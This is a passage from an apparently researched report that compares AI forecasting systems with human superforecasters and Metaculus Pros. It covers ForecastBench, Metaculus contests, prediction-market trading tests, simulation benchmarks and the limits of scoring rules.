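No results from the superforecaster round planned for autumn 2026 appear to be public as of early December.

### Pros against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus collects new human forecasts for each comparison. In spring 2026, ten Pros had three days to forecast each shared question, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots got the same question for the last 90 minutes of those three days, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from them to prevent copying. The bot team was the ten bots that had done best on other questions. On a yes-or-no question, each team's answer was the median of its members' forecasts.

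The schedule slightly favours the bots, because a Pro may have last looked at a question a day or two before it closed. The table gives the bot team's head-to-head score, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
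| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval is estimated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reported on 1 December 2026. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the Pros gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, such as 0.61 instead of 0.50. A score of −0.26 would mean 0.501 instead of 0.500.

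The first four seasons gave little sign of a near tie a year later. In its report on the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus saw no clear trend. The models then got better, and so did people's ability to build on them. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple bot that gave OpenAI's o3 a single prompt came second out of 96. By spring 2026, Metaculus reports, the best bot of that kind came 18th out of 173, and the ten highest-placed outside builders who answered its survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later model.

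*AI forecasting in 2026* estimates how much scaffolding helps. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with elaborate scaffolds beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold added about as much as nine months of model progress. This also explains why Metaculus's leaderboard of plain models looked so different from the team contest. In May 2026, the leaderboard still showed the Pros about 16 points ahead of the best model, with parity projected for June 2027.

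Easier questions may also have contributed. The standard deviation of the differences between the teams on individual questions fell from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to about 18 in spring 2026. This could have happened because the bots became better forecasters, or because more of the questions had obvious answers, so that both teams' forecasts were close to 0 or 1 and neither could gain much on the other.

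Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. In summer, four Pros did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. With 274 bots and only ten Pros, bots would have taken most of those places if the ranking were down to luck, so this is decent evidence of the Pros' skill.

One possible reason the teams still tied is that bots gain more than pros from being combined. Pros discuss the questions, so they are likely to share some errors, while the bots work separately and their errors can cancel out. But adding more bots doesn't always help. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer because the weak ones lowered the median.

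### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest of about fifty questions, open to both people and bots. Metaculus's own simple bots have done respectably in it. In spring 2026, one built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. That percentile overstates the bot's performance, because only 54 entrants answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The bot also ranked 33rd among those 54, which put it in the lower half of regular participants.

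Specialised systems do much better. People took the first two places that spring, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August 2026, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, ahead of a person with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports these standings. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup.

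By November, Alexander was writing that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and an Economist article about the Cup. The Cup is weak evidence that they beat top humans, because it has fifty questions, many about the same few news stories, and the order at the top depends heavily on luck. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, and one of Preseen's bots dropped from the top ten to about 40th. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the results to exhibition matches. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus (2026).

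Bots seem to be strongest in finance. Preseen's bot also beat every human entrant to win Metaculus's Market Pulse contest, which has only financial questions.

### What a non-significant difference shows

It is tempting to read the summer p-value of 0.935 as a 93.5% chance that the teams are equally good, or at least as better evidence of equality than the spring result. It is neither. The p-value is high because the measured gap happened to be close to zero, and it says nothing about how precisely Metaculus measured that gap. The summer interval is in fact wider than the spring one, so the summer data are compatible with a larger lead for the Pros. (The spring report gives a p-value of 0.247, but that is one-sided. The two-sided equivalent is about 0.49.)

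Showing parity requires a different test, which first sets how large a difference would matter and then checks that the whole interval lies inside that margin. Weighting the spring and summer results by their precision gives a combined score of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. The teams would count as equal with a margin of five points but not with a margin of three. Metaculus set no margin beforehand, and anyone choosing one now would know which conclusion it leads to.

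The two seasons show that the large lead of 2025 is gone, since both intervals exclude a gap of 20 points, or even 10.

The evidence on ForecastBench's market questions is less precise. Dominus calculated that Cassi beat the market by 0.0220 Brier points (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403) and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354), which puts Cassi ahead by 0.0047. The two errors are plausibly independent because the forecasters answered different questions. If they are, the interval for the difference runs from a 0.029 lead for Cassi to a 0.020 lead for the superforecasters. Nobody described the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025 as parity, and that gap was also 0.020, measured over all questions.

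The Forecasting Research Institute was fairly careful about this, noting that the human forecasts date from 2024, that the statistical extrapolation from them becomes less reliable with time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It concludes that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. "Likely reached parity" is a reasonable summary if "likely" is read as expressing real uncertainty, but the institute's post on X said that several models were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, which many readers will take to mean that they perform equally well.

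The results so far also don't show whether AI will stay tied or pull ahead. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error comes from the unpredictability of the events themselves. If they are right, AI scores should level off about where they are now, but if the trend continues, the best systems should be well ahead within a year or two.

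### How good is the human baseline?

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected within days of the institute's announcement. It called the human scores a snapshot of individuals "working largely alone, with minimal updating", and contrasted this with its own team forecasts.

The first part of this is overstated, since the participants could confer for about half of the nine days. But each question had only eight forecasts on average, and sometimes only three, so the median was less reliable than it would be in a Good Judgment commission, which uses at least 16 people.

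The complaint about updating is correct, but it applies to both sides. An AI entry also gives a single forecast for each market question and can't revise it when the news changes. The comparison is therefore even-handed, but it leaves out something clients pay superforecasters to do. AI systems can update more cheaply than people, but whether they would gain more or less from frequent updating is an open question.

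The age of the forecasts creates two problems, one of which is statistical. The superforecasters' score on market questions is based on only 57 resolved questions, all answered on one date in July 2024, yet that score counts as much towards their overall score as their 521 dataset forecasts. Each new round makes the AI scores more precise, but adjusting for question difficulty can't make the superforecasters' score any less uncertain.

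The other problem is that people may have improved. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment with 991 participants in which forecasters who had an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo were 24–28% more accurate. De Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. A superforecaster in 2026 might score considerably better than in 2024, and the institute's reference would not reflect this. A new round would capture the improvement, but part of it would come from AI, which makes "human performance" harder to define.

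Good Judgment also pointed out that Metaculus's Pros had led the bots in every contest "by a large margin". That was accurate in July. Six weeks later, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result, so a comparison with newly collected human forecasts now also ends in a near tie. This result is the best reply to the objection about the frozen baseline, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because Pros are not the same people as superforecasters and Metaculus's questions resolve within months.

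A commenter on the forum version of the post by Bastani and colleagues thought it was unfair to compare a single model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, since a median usually beats the typical member. This was a good objection in 2025, when GPT-4.5 was the leading entry. It applies less to Cassi, which also combines several forecasts. Metaculus avoids the problem by comparing ten bots with ten Pros.

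Whether AI forecasts better than people depends on which people it is compared with. AI has outperformed the median member of the public since 2025. In spring 2026, the best bots tied with a team of Pro forecasters, but nearly every Pro outperformed every individual bot.

### The supplied market price

Each market question on ForecastBench comes with the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, and that price is already a good forecast. GPT-4.5's answers were almost identical to these prices, and Good Judgment criticizes the July announcement for not mentioning this or examining whether the leading systems forecast independently.

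In August 2026 Dominus worked out what a forecaster would earn by simply submitting the supplied price. Because ForecastBench uses the price on the due date to measure difficulty, someone who submitted that price would have a rescaled Brier score equal to the pool's average difficulty, 0.0769. The older, supplied price is less accurate by 0.0076. On the Brier Index, where higher is better, copying it therefore scores

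100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.93

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Anyone who copies the supplied price | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| Always answering 0.5 | about 50 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a system that returns the number given in the question.

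Dominus's stricter test compared 527 entries with the market price on the due date. It found 442 significantly worse and none significantly better after correction for multiple testing. Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were shown, but that was an earlier price. An entry that copied the earlier price would have averaged 0.0076 worse than the due-date price, and over a few thousand questions it could have been among the 442. An entry that improved on the supplied price, but by less than the market did over the next ten days, would get no credit. The test is fair for systems that can look up current prices. For a model that saw only the old price, the better comparison is the score from copying that price.

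The figures for the baseline models come from ForecastBench, which runs each model twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Across 30 pairs of runs, including the price raised the index by a median of 15.7 points and helped in all but one. Models given the price still finished about three points below the score for copying it, so their changes to the price made the forecasts worse on average.

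These baseline models cannot search for news, which largely explains why they were barely better than a coin toss without the price. The experiment doesn't show that Cassi's system, which does its own research, would do as badly without it. Nobody has tested outside entries both with and without the price.

Some of the leading entries stay very close to the market. Up to 67% of the forecasts from one anonymous entry in the top 30 were within half a percentage point of a market price, and the figures for two others were 58% and 47%. This doesn't prove copying, because many market questions are nearly settled and a system that worked out the answer itself would often end up at nearly the same number. Dominus makes this point too, and adds that outside teams don't publish their prompts.

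### Why the superforecasters had the price too

The human question set included the market price for all 90 of its market questions because Karger and colleagues wanted people and models to forecast with the same information. Withholding the price would also have been hard to enforce, because anyone can look it up. The superforecasters used it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right," and another moved towards the crowd's forecast because the crowd was more confident.

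The price therefore made AI and the superforecasters harder to tell apart, but it did not give AI an unfair advantage. Suppose that both sides accept the price on 80% of the questions, and that the superforecasters are better by 0.05 Brier points on the remaining 20%. The average gap is then only 0.01. Because four-fifths of the questions contribute nothing to the comparison, the organisers need about five times as many to detect the difference. A benchmark that supplies a strong forecast to everyone will tend to show parity sooner than one that doesn't, even if the same forecasters take part in both.

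If a system ties with the superforecasters after both have seen the market price, it is about as good as they are at improving a price, which is a useful skill for a trader. But a government that wants a forecast about something no market covers needs a system that can forecast without a price to start from, and the market half of ForecastBench can't show whether any system can do that. The dataset questions are a closer test because no crowd forecast exists for them, but performance on them depends mostly on data and base rates.

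### Does AI know anything the market doesn't?

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still have useful information, and there is a simple way to find out. Take the average of the forecast f and the market price m. For any outcome o, its Brier score is

½(f − o)² + ½(m − o)² − ¼(f − m)²

The first two terms are the average of the two scores. The third lowers the blend's score when the forecasts disagree. Suppose the market scores 0.100 and an AI system 0.110, and their squared disagreement averages 0.03. The blend scores 0.105 − 0.0075 = 0.0975, which beats the market although the AI alone does not. A system that copies the price never disagrees with it, so blending the two doesn't improve on the market.

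Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster passed a test of this kind. Flahavan reports in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* that it trailed the consensus on heavily traded markets, but that its forecasts combined with the latest price were more accurate than the price alone. Vaticinus Research, by contrast, found that frontier LLMs in general add almost no information beyond the price. The two results are compatible if AIA Forecaster's extra information comes more from its research and scaffold than from the underlying model.

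In July 2026, the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, according to a summary by Good Judgment. The AI system was backtested, with controls on what it could know. It only matched the market, and its written reasoning shows that this was because it drew on market forecasts. It relied heavily on "market-based trackers" before the April 2026 meeting, and it started from the futures market and Polymarket before the September 2025 meeting.

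Good Judgment reports that superforecasters did better than the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but the superforecasters' Brier score for that meeting was less than 0.01 better than the market's, and a forecast of 100% makes no allowance for error. The Federal Reserve makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen, most of which markets predict well.

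Good Judgment argues more broadly that a system anchored to market prices will make the market's mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, futures traders suddenly bet that interest rates would stop rising. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. The example illustrates the argument well, but Good Judgment chose it after the outcome was known, and developers don't have to build AI forecasters around market prices.

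The company has also published a comparison without any AI in it. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), superforecasters score 0.086 on 16 races the day before the election and Polymarket scores 0.101, assuming that the Democrat wins Alaska. (With a Republican win the scores are 0.108 and 0.130.) Most of the difference comes from three states:

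| Race | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Contribution to the gap of 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.006 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.003 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.002 |

The percentages are for the Democratic candidate, who won all three races. The superforecasters were more optimistic about the Democrats each time, so their three successes may reflect a single correct judgment about the national mood. If Republicans had done slightly better, the result could have been reversed.

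Profits are another kind of evidence. At a conference in the summer of 2026, the founder of Preseen told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. FutureSearch was beating the stock market by 25%. These results can be consistent with ForecastBench's leaderboard, on which nobody reliably beats the market price, because the tasks differ. ForecastBench scores a system on every question, including hundreds whose outcomes traders already consider nearly certain, while a trader can skip those and bet only where the price looks wrong.

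An AI can also go through hundreds of markets a week, whereas a person who finds a mispriced market may need hours to study it and can bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. Preseen's founder did not expect to repeat the profit, because its AI had already made most of the easy profits and similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. The profit therefore shows that AI can find errors in neglected markets faster than people do. It is weaker evidence that AI would forecast better than a superforecaster who had time to study the same question.

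### What a fair comparison needs

None of the existing comparisons has everything one would want.

| Comparison | Same questions? | Same time? | Market price | Human side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 2024 round | Yes | Yes | Supplied to both | Median of about eight superforecasters |
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | No | No, two years apart | Supplied to both | The answers from 2024 |
| Metaculus, Pros against bots | Yes | Within three days | Not supplied | Median of ten Pros |
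| Financial Times | Yes | No, AI forecast afterwards | AI looked it up | Superforecasters |

Metaculus's design is the strongest of the four, and its main weakness is its small size. Organisers who can collect more human forecasts would benefit from keeping its other features: fresh answers from both sides, forecasts hidden from the opposing team, and a bot team chosen using separate questions.

Giving the market price to both AI and human forecasters is fair if the organisers also publish the score for copying it, as Dominus recommends. This takes almost no extra work, because ForecastBench's software already computes what is needed. To measure independent forecasting, organisers could write questions that have not appeared on any market. Leaving the price out of the prompt is not enough, because agents with search and people with a browser can look it up.

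Organisers also have to decide what the human forecasters may use. If a ministry already pays a panel of forecasters and is considering replacing it with an AI, it should compare the AI with the panel working as it normally does, with discussion, updates and any AI tools its members like. If the ministry only wants to know whether a subscription to an AI forecaster is worth the money, it should compare the panel's accuracy with and without the AI's forecasts. How much the AI adds depends partly on whether its mistakes differ from the panel's, so an AI that only ties with the panel could still be well worth buying, and one that narrowly beats it might add very little.

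## Tests beyond standard forecasting questions

AI systems have caught up with expert forecasters mostly on yes-or-no questions that resolve within months. An investor also has to decide how much to stake on a forecast, and a health ministry may want to know what a vaccination campaign would achieve, or how likely a once-in-a-century epidemic is. Researchers have tested agents as investors fairly often, by letting them trade. There is much less evidence on how well agents predict the effects of policies or estimate the probability of rare events.

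### What a trading profit measures

If a prediction-market contract that pays $1 costs q dollars and the event's true probability is p, a stake of s dollars buys s/q contracts and has an expected profit of

s × (p/q − 1)

An agent that correctly puts an event's probability at 0.60 can expect to earn 20% by buying a contract on it at 0.50, but nothing by buying at 0.60. Profit therefore measures how much an agent improves on the market price, whereas a Brier score also rewards an agent for agreeing with a good price. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider profit the stricter test because the agent has to be right where the crowd is wrong.

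A trader who is usually right can still lose money. Someone who buys 20 contracts at 95 cents each spends $19, and if 18 of them pay out $1, they have been right 90% of the time and lost $1. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which training made an agent's predictions more accurate but its trading worse, with the most accurate version losing 14.8%.

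Profit also depends on how the agent bets. *Beyond Forecasting* applies five betting rules to the same archive of 59 Polymarket decisions. Betting $10 on nearly every forecast lost 10.7%. Betting in proportion to the gap between forecast and price lost 55.5%, because some of the largest gaps came from forecasts that were confident but wrong. The paper's own rule, which dropped doubtful bets and varied the stakes more cautiously, gained 15.9% on 42 trades. A profit on so few trades does not prove that the agent forecasts well, and the underlying forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always answering 0.5.

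Trading costs can cancel out a real forecasting advantage. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026), a study of Polymarket, reports a 1.8% fee for takers, who accept an existing offer, and no fee for makers, who post offers and wait. The difference between the buying and selling price is often another 2 to 5 cents. In a thin market there may be nobody to trade with, and exchanges frequently rejected orders in Prediction Arena for this reason. Simulated ("paper") trading usually assumes that every order goes through.

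The people who are willing to trade may also know more than the agent. In the Polymarket study, persistent makers earned 91.4% of their profit from how their contracts resolved and the rest from buying and selling beforehand. The losing accounts were mostly takers, who accept the offers that makers post. The agents in Prediction Arena could only be takers.

Luck is an even bigger problem. If an agent pays 0.50 for a contract that has a 0.55 probability of paying out 1, it earns 10% per bet on average, but the return on a single bet has a standard deviation of nearly 100%. Detecting this edge with 80% power would take about 780 independent bets. If costs raise the price paid to 0.52, the average return falls to 5.8% and the number of bets needed rises to about 2,160.

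### Live and replayed trading

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1, had six models trade cryptocurrency futures. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances, though Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports a slightly larger loss for ChatGPT, 63%. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes a currency-trading test in which Qwen, Kimi and Seed did best, GPT and GLM roughly broke even, and DeepSeek, which had come second in Alpha Arena, lost money along with MiniMax and Claude.

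In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), Barton, Constantakis and colleagues report on 3,505 accounts funded by users of their own platform. *KellyBench* (2026) replays a season of English football betting, and *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) replays three periods of the US stock market.

| Test | Period | Stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena | About two weeks, to 3 November 2025 | $10,000 of real money per model | −59% to +22%; four of six lost |
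| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | 12 January to 9 March 2026 | $10,000 of real money per model | −30.8% to −16.0%; all six lost |
| Prediction Arena, Polymarket | 9 February to 9 March 2026 | Real money | −2.7% to 0%; average −1.1% |
| DX Terminal Pro (Barton and colleagues) | 26 February to 18 March 2026 | 4,984 ether from users | 16.2% of accounts made a profit |
| KellyBench | 2023–24 season, replayed | Simulated | Best model lost 8% on average |
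| rta-bench-1 (Wang) | 2020, 2022 and 2026, replayed | $100,000, simulated | No run showed significant stock-picking skill |

The results are poor, though most of these tests don't include the newest models. They also show that returns are a poor measure of forecasting ability. Prediction Arena's Kalshi test mainly tested weather forecasting, since between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions concerned the weather. An early version of Grok 4.20 predicted outcomes best, with 51.9% of its settled positions profitable, but it finished with a lower return than GLM-4.7, which had 30.9% profitable. Grok had been 15.5% ahead on 6 February, but five days later it lost 9% in a few hours when several related bets failed together. On Polymarket, the best result among the six models was 0%, from a model that made no trades.

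Fees cut heavily into returns in DX Terminal Pro, where agents traded minor cryptocurrencies. Each swap cost 2.3%, so buying a coin and selling it at the same price lost about 4.5%. Barton and colleagues' later platform had much lower fees and mostly used simulated money, but its agents still profited on only 41% of trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders. That sample came from a leaderboard, so it may overstate how well ordinary traders do.

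A profitable agent may simply have held assets that rose. Wang estimated that exposure to the whole market and to styles such as growth stocks accounted for 78% of the return in the median of 91 runs. Two runs of the same model differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart. The six models were small or mid-sized, so a stronger one might do better.

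A trading system's good return may have little to do with its language model. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, report that a paper-trading account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, against 14.4% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. Their system combines language models with fixed trading rules, but this account ran on fixed fallbacks instead of the models' analysis.

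People who lose money are also less likely to talk about their results. More than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the U.S. midterms, according to CBS News (*Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*). *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups election traders on Kalshi by how often they traded. The only group that made money was the most active 0.2% of users, which earned 1.5% of the amount it traded.

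This matters for the founders' stories on Astral Codex Ten, such as the bot that turned $35 into $2 million. Sixteen successful double-or-nothing bets would turn $35 into $2.3 million. If 65,536 people tried this with fair coins, one would succeed on average, and that person's story is the one we would hear. A bot that bets on hundreds of markets a week is less likely to have succeeded by luck. But the founders sell AI forecasts, and checking their claims would require the full record of every account they ran, including any they abandoned.

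Preseen's founder noted that other AI systems compete for the same trades, so profits can also shrink without any loss of skill. The investing app Public began letting customers' AI agents trade event contracts in September 2026, according to *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

### If X is done, what follows?

Suppose a forecaster answers two conditional questions, giving a 30% chance of a recession if a tax bill passes and a 50% chance if it fails. The bill passes and there is no recession. The first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09, but nobody can score the second, so the forecaster's most useful claim, that the bill makes a recession 20 points less likely, goes untested. Conditions that rarely come true also leave most questions unscored. If one bill in ten passes, 1,000 questions about what happens after passage yield about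 100 scores.

Even perfect conditional forecasts would not reveal what a policy does. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win. A weak economy could help them win and then simply continue. Suppose that the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before the election, and that the winner has no effect on it:

| Economy before the election | Democrats win | Bad economy a year later, whoever wins |
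|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 60% |
| Strong | 30% | 20% |

The chance of a bad economy is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% after a Democratic win and 32% after a Republican one. The 16-point difference is correct as a conditional forecast, but the causal effect is zero.

One proposed remedy is to forecast each combination of circumstances separately. In the table, the probability in a weak economy is 60% whether Democrats or Republicans win. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out an important circumstance, and Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs customers to a separate function when they control the condition, such as how much to fund a project.

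*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) runs a simulated world up to a certain point, gives the model a written report on it, and then replays the future 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happens is its true probability q, so the benchmark can score a forecast f by (f − q)², without the noise of a single outcome. It can also replay the same world with and without a policy, which shows what would have happened otherwise.

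In one test, 24 models forecast a strategy game, then learned one fact about its future and revised their forecasts. Where the fact mattered, the models revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the revisions did not improve the forecasts. No model did as well as a baseline that ignored the fact and used the results of other games.

The models did better in a simulated epidemic, where they had to predict infections after a vaccination campaign. All 23 that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. When there was no vaccination, however, only seven of 24 beat a forecast made from textbook equations using only the report. Lee and colleagues requested the lowest available level of reasoning, so the models could probably have done better.

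### Long-range forecasts

Market prices and consistency checks are only partial substitutes for outcomes that are decades away. Astral Codex Ten instead compared forecasts from two AI systems and a human superforecaster on whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and the superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be wrong in the same way, especially if they relied on similar evidence.

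Lee and colleagues could check long forecasts immediately in their simulations. They asked models for a 75th percentile, a value that the outcome should exceed only 25% of the time. In the strategy game, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded it 55.8% of the time. The same error appeared in real data. In forecasts of US measles cases from 1928 to 1962, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82.3% of the time. This suggests that the simulation can reveal weaknesses that also affect real forecasts, though 20 weeks is a much shorter horizon than that of a forecast for 2040.

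### Rare catastrophes

If a benchmark has 1,000 independent questions about disasters, each with a true probability of 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens. In that case, a forecaster who called them all impossible would get a perfect score. Questions about the most extreme disasters, such as human extinction, could never be resolved as "yes" because nobody would be left to record the outcome.

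Researchers can rerun a simulation many times to count how often a rare event happens, then compare forecasts with its true probability. Lee and colleagues used a city simulator with fires, plane crashes and other disasters to write 940 questions with true probabilities of at most 5%. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated by less.

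Some of this exaggeration may come from how the researchers selected the questions. If half the events in a set have a probability of 1% and half 9%, and the report gives no way to tell them apart, a forecaster who says 5% every time is well calibrated. But the forecaster seems to exaggerate fivefold if an evaluator looks only at the 1% events. A simulated disaster also follows rules that a programmer wrote, while the main difficulty in forecasting a real catastrophe may be that nobody knows the mechanism.

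### Questions nobody has asked

Every test described above gives the forecaster a question. In practice, a forecaster may be most useful for noticing a danger that nobody had considered, and no answer key exists for that. In August 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Conditional Trees*, a method for generating informative questions, with AI risk as its case study.

A question is informative if its answer would change a forecast that matters. For example, experts might put a long-term risk at 10%, and say they would raise that estimate to 30% if a certain event happened by next year and lower it to 5% if it did not. This criterion measures what the experts expect to learn, so it can't reveal a danger that none of them has considered. An evaluator could have systems write questions now and, in a few years, ask a panel which important events the questions didn't cover, but the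 panel's judgment of importance would then become the ground truth.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A warning can prevent what it predicts. If a forecaster gives an epidemic an 80% chance, and the government acts on the forecast and prevents the epidemic, the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.64 even though it was very useful.

A forecast can also bring about what it predicts, and then the scoring rule may reward dishonesty. Suppose a trusted system publishes a probability f that a bank will fail, and frightened depositors raise the true probability to 0.2 + 0.6f. The only forecast that matches the resulting probability is 0.5, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. For any forecast, the expected score is

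0.2 + 0.2f(1 − f)

The expected Brier score falls to 0.20 if the system forecasts either 0, which reassures depositors, or 1, which causes a run. Both score better than an honest forecast. The Brier score is strictly proper only when the forecast doesn't affect the event. Xu and colleagues list this kind of feedback among the problems for future research to solve.

An agent that can act has more direct ways to influence an outcome. *Who Aggregates Information?* describes five-minute markets in which a late shock can flip the result, and Astral Codex Ten mentions bettors who threatened journalists to suppress information. Agents can also move a price together without planning to. On Barton and colleagues' platform, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts, all running the same model, bought the same token within an hour. A forecast that the token would rise could have come true because so many copies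 of the model acted on it.

Benchmark builders can keep forecasts secret until the questions resolve, avoid events that an agent could easily influence, and limit what the agent can do. Prediction Arena's agents could search the web, take notes and trade, but had no other tools. Such limits protect the test but make it less like a deployment in which an agent has email and a budget.

### Better decisions and other work

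A more accurate forecast doesn't always improve a decision. If a flood barrier costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of damage, it is worth building whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 10%. Correcting a forecast from 40% to 60% would therefore not change the decision. People may also ignore a forecast they dislike. When FutureSearch's system forecast a 1% chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, Alexander, whose political allies were campaigning for such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside the system's range.

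Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that much of the value of forecasting may lie in the process. He cites research by Tetlock and colleagues in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation. A minister who gets a forecast from an AI misses that benefit.

None of the benchmarks and trading tests above measures whether people make better decisions with AI forecasts. The earlier experiment with 991 participants showed that an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, but it did not study decisions based on those forecasts. A direct test would give AI forecasts to a random half of a group of managers or officials and compare the results of their decisions with those of the other half.

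There is better evidence that forecasting scores track general ability. An earlier version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports that, across 23 models, ForecastBench scores have a correlation of 0.68 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many public benchmarks. Scores on the newer version of the simulation have a correlation of 0.86 with the index and 0.90 with Metaculus's FutureEval, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench. After adjusting for general ability, the researchers could not show that the simulation shared a further skill with any of the real-world forecasting benchmarks they checked.

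General ability may not carry over to trading, either. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested 21 models for 50 days, and those that ranked high on a general leaderboard did not earn better returns, although 50 days is too short to measure trading skill well. None of these studies reports a correlation between forecasting scores and performance on professional work such as GDPval or the Remote Labor Index. Evaluators could calculate one for models that have taken both kinds of test, but they would again need to adjust for general ability.
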